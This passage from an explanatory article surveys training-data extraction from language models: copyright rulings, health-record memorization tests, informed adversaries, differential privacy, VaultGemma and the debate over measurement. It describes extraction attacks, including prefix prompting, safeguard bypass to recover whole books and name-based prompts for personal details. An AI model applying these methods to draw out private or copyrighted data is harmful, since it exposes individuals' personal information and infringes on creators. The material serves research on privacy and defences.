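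### Does a model contain a copy?

Extraction could also matter for the separate legal question of whether the model itself is an illegal copy of the works it has memorized. GEMA, a German music rights organisation, sued OpenAI, and in November 2025 a regional court in Munich found that ChatGPT's output infringed copyright in song lyrics and that the model contained a copy of them. OpenAI announced an appeal the following month.

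Ahmed and colleagues cite the case as an example of extraction with simple prompts. Someone who wants the lyrics of a well-known song may need to know only its title. OpenAI's objection against the Times, that the user already had part of the text, would be weaker there.

An English court reached the opposite conclusion the same year about Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Getty Images had sued its developer, Stability AI, and the court held that the model wasn't an infringing copy of Getty's photographs.

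According to Lemley and Cooper's *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (2026), American courts haven't yet decided the question. Lemley is a law professor who used to represent Meta, Anthropic and Stability AI in copyright cases, and Cooper is a computer scientist who worked on several of the extraction studies.

Lemley and Cooper start from how a model stores memorized text. Its weights hold statistical relationships rather than the text itself, and these may or may not produce the text when the model generates a reply. Courts have never had to decide whether something that might reproduce a work counts as a copy of it, and the statute and earlier cases give little help. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to take a functional approach and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if it's "straightforward to extract that work in outputs".

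On this approach, one model could contain a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *The Duchess War*. The attacker's prior knowledge would also matter, because extraction is less straightforward if it requires half the text, a way around safeguards or millions of attempts. Gemini looks like a strong candidate for containing a copy of *Harry Potter*, because it produced most of the book from an opening line or so, at a cost of $2.44. Claude produced a more complete copy, but this required bypassing its safeguards and cost about $120. The case looks weak for an article if a model produces a few sentences of it after a huge number of prompts.

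Evidence of extraction has mattered in American court cases about training. In 2025, two federal judges ruled that training on books was fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. As Ahmed and colleagues point out, both judges noted that the authors who sued hadn't brought compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their books.

Lemley and Cooper don't think the rule they predict is good policy, and they suggest changes to the law. Under the rule, a company's liability could depend on how well its safeguards work, even if the model's weights stay the same. A court would then have to decide whether to judge the model alone or the chatbot together with its filters.

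## Is it fair to assume an attacker who already knows part of the data?

Most of the high extraction rates come from tests in which the attacker already has the text leading up to the target. Critics object that such an attacker has little left to gain from the model, and that prompts taken from the training data make a model appear to leak more than it does in ordinary use.

### A test on health records

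In MIT News' *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT computer scientist who works on machine learning in health care, sees "very little risk of harm" if an attacker must know the date and value of a dozen of a patient's laboratory tests to extract anything more. Someone who can get that much protected data has little to gain from attacking a model for the rest.

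Ghassemi co-wrote the study behind the article. That study, *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025), tested EHRMamba2, a model that works with medical codes instead of ordinary text. Given the start of a patient's history as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs, procedures and lab tests, it predicts how the sequence continues. The model's training data was MIMIC-IV, a public collection of hospital records without the patients' names.

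The researchers compared attackers with different amounts of knowledge. The weakest knew nothing, the next knew the patient's age, and the others knew the first 10, 20 or 50 codes of the patient's record. All of them could prompt the model but couldn't inspect it.

For 3,000 patients from the training data, the next 100 codes the model generated came closer to the real record as the prompt got longer. But the closest matches were mostly short histories full of routine lab tests with normal results, from which an attacker would learn very little.

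The researchers then looked at diagnoses that carry a stigma. They removed any code directly related to the condition from the prompt, had the model continue the record many times, and flagged the patient if the diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of the continuations. The table shows how many of the flagged patients really had such a diagnosis. The totals are calculated from the paper's precision figures.

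| Attacker's knowledge | Infectious disease | Substance abuse | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | none flagged | none flagged | none flagged |
| First 10 codes | 6 of 17 | 49 of 105 | 8 of 9 |
| First 20 codes | 8 of 18 | 41 of 69 | 11 of 15 |
| First 50 codes | 23 of 56 | 162 of 281 | 202 of 280 |

An attacker who knew only a patient's age learned nothing. When the attacker had 50 codes from each patient's hospital record, 72% of the patients the model flagged for a mental health condition had one, compared with 6% of all patients. The model still missed almost nine in ten patients with such a condition. An attacker with 50 codes already knows a great deal about a patient, but may not know about a mental health condition.

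Much of this is probably medical inference, which would work equally well on patients the model had never seen. In one case, the prompt included a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV, which Tonekaboni and colleagues considered a reasonable deduction. They were more worried about a 48-year-old with a history of falls, for whom the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations without any clear sign of it in the prompt. But falls can be a sign of heavy drinking.

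To separate memorization from inference, the researchers changed only the patient's age in the prompt. If a small change made the diagnosis disappear, they would conclude that the model had memorized that individual. In the two cases they show in detail, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, the predictions stayed similar for people of similar ages. This is a lenient test, because a model that had memorized the record might still predict the diagnosis from the codes, whatever the age.

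Tonekaboni and colleagues ran a more informative test, using membership inference to compare 10,000 records from inside and outside the training data. They used up to 1,024 tokens of each record and found no significant difference between the two groups. If the model barely distinguishes patients in its training data from other patients, it probably didn't recall most of the diagnoses in the table.

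Patients with rare conditions are easier to identify, so the researchers also tried prompts with an age and a code that occurred only once in the training data. Two of these codes worried them, one for sedative dependence and one for a mild manic episode. But an attacker who knows either code already knows the sensitive fact, which is Ghassemi's point.

### What a partly informed attacker might still want

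Ghassemi's objection is strongest when the information an attacker already has is as sensitive and as well protected as the information they are trying to extract. Often it is less sensitive or less well protected. For example, a relative may know when someone went to hospital but not why, and a newspaper may show the opening of an article for free and charge for the rest.

An attacker could also prompt a model with part of a stolen record to try to recover the rest. In the two years before the MIT News article, the US Department of Health and Human Services recorded 747 breaches of health data that each affected more than 500 people. Most of these breaches resulted from hacking or other IT incidents. But they also suggest that a criminal who wants complete records could get them more directly by stealing them.

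Attackers with redacted copies of private documents have recovered some of the missing details from models trained further on those documents. This is the best evidence that knowing part of a text can help an attacker learn the rest. The argument is weak for public web pages, because the missing detail is usually on the same page as the part the attacker already knows.

The exception is a page that has since disappeared. The 2020 attack on GPT-2 recovered some text that was no longer on the original sites. Newer models could also retain deleted text. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google DeepMind's open Gemma 4 models were trained on data collected up to January 2025. If Larkmoor deleted Marta Quillon's email later that year, a model that had memorized it would still contain it, and Google couldn't recall the copies people had downloaded.

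A model helps an attacker recover text deleted from a website only if other copies are also gone or hard to find. Common Crawl leaves old captures in its bulk files even after a removal request, so an attacker could look there first. The GPT-2 examples show that text can survive in a model after it is removed from a website, but not that the model held the only remaining copy.

Public information can also do harm outside the setting in which someone shared it. Philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity evaluates a flow of information by the norms of its setting, not only by whether the information is secret. Marta Quillon gave her number to customers waiting for chairs. If a chatbot listed it with her home address for a stranger who asked about her, that could violate her privacy even if both details were already online.

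Tonekaboni and colleagues apply the same theory to medicine. They want a model to suggest tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, but not for a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and knee pain because the training data records that patient's tuberculosis. Both diagnoses may be correct, but only the second reveals something about an individual that the symptoms don't suggest.

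This argument about norms answers the claim that public data can't be private, but it doesn't show how much harm extraction causes. The attack on ChatGPT produced real people's contact details, so models can move such details into a new setting. To show that this harmed anyone, researchers would have to compare the model with a search engine that finds the same details.

Secrecy matters even less for copyright. In their work on extraction through commercial interfaces, Liu and colleagues point out that a famous book's text isn't free to distribute just because a model can easily predict it. This reply has the strongest evidence, since researchers have extracted nearly whole novels from commercial models.

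An attacker could also learn from public records how to extract private ones. Company emails tend to have the same layout whether they are public or confidential, so an attacker could practise on Larkmoor's public messages and then use the same prompts to look for private ones.

In experiments, other people's emails helped attackers extract a target's address, and knowing the subject and format of a set of conversations helped as much as having a redacted copy. But the researchers knew the corpora they were testing, so these results don't show that such knowledge would let an attacker extract private text from a commercial model. A shared format also makes text easier to guess, so some apparent successes wouldn't be leaks.

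### Who has carried out extractions?

Researchers and experts working for parties in lawsuits carried out the successful extractions described so far. These show that extraction is possible, but not how often criminals try it or succeed. A criminal with a working method would have good reason to keep it quiet, and victims would have trouble identifying the source. If a stranger calls Marta Quillon, she can't tell whether the caller got her number from a language model, a stolen address book or Larkmoor's website.

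### Prompts from training data and ordinary use

Barmina and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether training prefixes exaggerate the risk in ordinary use. They distinguish a model's capability to reproduce training text, which they measure with prefixes from the corpus, from its propensity to do so without such help. For any measure of copying, let f_c be the result with training prefixes and f_p the result with another kind of prompt. Their propensity score is

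PM = f_p / (f_p + f_c).

If everyday sentences lead to copying in 1% of replies and training prefixes in 9%, the score is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. A score of 0.5 means that both kinds of prompt produce equal amounts of copying.

For near-verbatim copying, natural sentences scored from 0.017 to 0.201, and training prefixes produced between 4 and 57 times as much copying. The gap remained when the researchers generated ten replies to each prompt. At least one reply contained a long copied passage for 21.1% to 35.9% of the training prefixes, but for only 3.3% to 7.2% of the natural sentences.

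But without any prompt, Olmo 3 scored 0.744, so it copied almost three times as much as it did with training prefixes. The longest passages were mostly code, which is rarely sensitive, but a test with training prefixes still doesn't set an upper limit on what a model reproduces by itself.

The researchers tested base models and chose their sentences to control how closely the prompts resembled the corpus. They didn't test requests that give a document's title, author or topic without quoting it, which are common in real use and might fall between the two extremes. A low score also doesn't mean a particular document is safe. Two models can have the same score even if one copies a hundred times as much as the other.

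The objection is largely right about everyday sentences. Defenders of the standard test reply that it isn't meant to measure everyday use. Security researchers usually test a system against a stronger attacker than they expect to meet, because a defence that stops a strong attacker should also stop weaker ones.

### The informed adversary

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, take this approach to its limit. Suppose a developer trains a model on a dataset D, and let z be the one record the attacker wants. An informed adversary has

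- every other record in D,
- the trained model's parameters,
- the training algorithm and its settings,
- and possibly some side knowledge about z.

The researchers call this adversary unrealistic, but justify it partly by the usual security argument that a defense that works against a strong attacker also works against weaker ones. They also assume the attacker knows the training algorithm, following the general rule that a system's security shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret.

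A simple average shows how much the other records can reveal. If Larkmoor published the average salary of its ten employees, someone who knew nine of the salaries could calculate the tenth. The same idea works for simple statistical models such as linear and logistic regression. Training stops at the parameters θ that minimise the total loss, where the gradients of the individual losses (the directions in which each record would push the parameters) add up to zero:

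∇ℓ(θ, z) + Σᵢ ∇ℓ(θ, zᵢ) = 0.

The attacker can calculate the sum over the known records zᵢ, which gives the gradient for z, and then solve for z.

Neural networks don't allow such a neat solution, so Balle and colleagues trained a second network to predict the missing record from a model's parameters. The second network recovered recognisable images from small image classifiers, including one with 55,000 parameters. Knowing the target model's starting parameters made the reconstructions much better, but the attacker didn't need to know the random order in which the developer had used the data. To train the second network, an attacker needs examples of models paired with the records that went into them, which would be extremely expensive to produce for a large language model.

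The informed adversary has every document in the corpus except Marta Quillon's email, and may know nothing about that email. The attacker in the standard extraction test has the email up to "Tel." but doesn't need any other document. Balle and colleagues treat such partial knowledge of the target as one kind of side knowledge, so a single attacker could have both the other documents and part of the email.

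An outsider can't become an informed adversary just by downloading Common Crawl, because it doesn't show which pages a developer kept for training. If the model is fully open, an outsider can get all the other records, but the target record is then public too.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Informed adversaries matter in practice because differential privacy is designed to withstand them. It limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Let A be the training algorithm, and let D and D′ be datasets that differ in one record. The algorithm satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every set S of possible models,

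Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

When ε and δ are small, training with or without Marta Quillon's email gives almost the same distribution of models. An attacker who examines the trained model learns little about whether the email was included, even if they have every other document. The usual method, DP-SGD, limits the size of each training example's gradient and adds random noise before updating the model.

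*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 1 billion parameters that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. Google used the training data of Gemma 2, about 13 trillion tokens, and achieved ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Since e² is about 7.4, including one more record can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the tiny allowance δ. Other developers apply differential privacy only when they train an existing model further, which protects the new data but not anything the model memorized earlier.

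The guarantee holds no matter what the attacker knows, but prior knowledge still affects the attacker's chances. Liu and colleagues cite a bound that shows how. If the attacker could guess a record correctly with probability p₀ without the model, then with the model the probability is at most

e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p₀) + δ.

Suppose the attacker knows all but the last four digits of Marta Quillon's number, so p₀ is 1 in 10,000. With ε = 2, the model can raise the attacker's chance to at most about 1 in 1,350. If the attacker had already narrowed the number down to two equally likely candidates, the limit would be 88%. Differential privacy limits how much the model adds to the attacker's knowledge, so its limit on the attacker's final chance is weaker when the attacker starts out knowing more.

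Liu and colleagues conclude that differential privacy and resistance to extraction are separate properties. A model can satisfy differential privacy and still produce a passage from a famous book, because the passage was easy to predict without that copy of the book. Conversely, training might raise the probability of a random string from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻¹⁵, which is an enormous change by the standards of differential privacy, but no attacker would ever see the string.

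Balle and colleagues are more optimistic, finding that even values of ε too large to prevent membership inference could prevent accurate reconstruction. The two conclusions are compatible because Balle and colleagues studied records with many unknown details, which an attacker has almost no chance of guessing, while Liu and colleagues include text that is highly predictable once the attacker has the words before it.

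Repetition weakens the protection more. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and Sinha and colleagues warn that repeated sequences count as separate records. Their sampling could include the same document up to seven times. Under the standard rule for groups of records, the factor for k copies is e^(kε). With five copies and ε = 2, it is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which raises the limit on the attacker's chance of guessing Marta Quillon's last four digits from 1 in 1,350 to about 69%. The real chance could be far lower, but the guarantee no longer rules out a leak. If fifty of her emails were in fifty different sequences, the guarantee would give her almost no formal protection.

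Differential privacy also makes models less capable. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.24, while Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size scored 39.75. An older GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 6.00. VaultGemma's developers say it is about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

### What developers test

Several of Google's model reports include the standard test, which prompts a model with prefixes from its training data. For *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google ran it on more than 700,000 training documents. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the same test and counts approximate copies, in which up to 10% of the text differs. It found about 24 times as much approximate as exact memorization, on average, but less memorization overall than in earlier Gemma models.

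Google then checked the memorized outputs for personal information and found none for either family of models. This is reassuring about long passages that contain personal details, but it doesn't directly test for the details themselves. If a model got Marta Quillon's phone number right but changed too much of the surrounding text, the output wouldn't count as memorized, so Google wouldn't check it.

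Developers also try to prevent memorization before they test for it. Google says it filtered Gemma 4's training data to remove certain personal information and to reduce the risk of "recitation".

The test on VaultGemma covered about a million training samples and found no exact or approximate memorization. If the samples were drawn at random, this result is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a memorization rate as high as 3 in a million. The 13 trillion training tokens make 130 billion passages of 100 tokens, so at that rate as many as 390,000 passages could be memorized.

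Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, looked for those passages where they were most likely to be. They used the examples from Google's extraction contest, each of which appears at least five times in the Pile and has only one continuation there. After removing examples that didn't convert properly to VaultGemma's tokens, they had 14,460.

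| Model | Exact copies, one attempt | Up to 10% different |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% |

With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate of exact copies rose to 9.8%. This was still about 30% below the rates for ordinary models of similar size, so differential privacy seems to have reduced but not eliminated memorization of repeated text.

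The model may have predicted some of these copies rather than memorized them. The researchers didn't have VaultGemma's corpus, and they don't report how often the model completes similar passages from outside it. But in one example, the model produced the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a long random-looking string, which it must have memorized because no one could guess the second half from the first. Memorizing it doesn't break the guarantee, which covers individual sequences but not text that occurs in many of them.

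Diwan and colleagues also looked for personal details with 200 short prompts such as "You can call Emily at". A web search confirmed that two replies contained details of real people, including one person's full name, employer and the employer's website. This is weaker evidence, and the researchers say it doesn't establish memorization. The prompts combined six templates with ten common first names, so only 60 were different, and the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, so there were at most 60 different replies. The attacker in this test didn't choose the targets and confirmed the details by finding them online.

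The two tests of VaultGemma both used true prefixes but sampled different passages. Google's test estimates how much of a typical sample is memorized, while Diwan and colleagues' test shows how the model handles widely copied text. Because widely copied text appears in more places, an attacker is more likely to have the prefix, but also more likely to have the rest of the text already.

### Do standard tests understate or overstate the risk?

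More and colleagues say their results reveal "a severe underestimation of information leakage risks" in earlier work. Luo and colleagues argue that evaluations substantially overestimate how much personal data leaks. Both can be right because they correct for different errors.

More and colleagues focus on memorized text that the standard test misses. The test usually allows one prompt and one model, while a real attacker can try many. They draw on composability, the principle from privacy research that several outputs based on the same data can together reveal more than any one of them. Most of their tests used randomly chosen passages of 50 tokens, which are hard to complete exactly by chance.

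Luo and colleagues are concerned with correct answers that aren't memorized. These can occur because email addresses and phone numbers are short and the prompt often contains much of the answer. They also tried eight membership inference methods on about 24,500 passages in 25 languages, all containing email addresses. The methods did little better than chance at telling which passages were in the training data.

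Suppose a standard test queries a model once for each of 10,000 personal details and gets 100 right, 60 by guessing and 40 from memorization. An attacker who tries many prompts and models gets 250 right, 110 by guessing and 140 from memorization. The standard figure of 100 overstates the 40 memorized details that single queries reveal, but understates the 140 that the persistent attacker can extract.

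To find out how large each error is, researchers need to run the same attack on text the model has never seen. In their work on what counts as extractable memorization, Cooper and colleagues turn this comparison into a formal test. They score a passage s by how readily the model produces it, then score N similar passages W₁, …, W_N from outside the training data, and calculate

p̂(s) = (1 + number of Wᵢ that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1).

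If 4 of 999 unseen passages score as high as the one in question, the result is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. A researcher who accepts a false alarm rate of 1% can say that the model memorized the passage.

Two of their examples show why this matters. When they asked the chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat a passage, it did so equally often for 3,000 training passages and 3,000 unseen ones, so success was not evidence of memorization. They also repeated an earlier experiment, which searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen quotation. On Llama 2 13B, the search worked both for a well-known line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training.

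The same comparison would strengthen More and colleagues' combined attack. If all 110 combinations of prompts and models were also tried on unseen text, any lucky guesses would raise the score that a training passage has to beat. The correction would probably be small for random 50-token passages, but it could be large for phone numbers.

Luo and colleagues made such a comparison for email addresses, and it supports their claim that many of the successes were guesses. But Cooper and colleagues warn that a passage that fails the test may still be memorized, because another prompt might bring it out. When Luo and colleagues looked for a particular person's details, they took only one reply per prompt, so a persistent attacker might find memorization that they missed.

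Neither study measures how often a real attacker would have the right prefix, or how much effort it would take to check the replies. More and colleagues do not determine when the extra information would be worth the effort.
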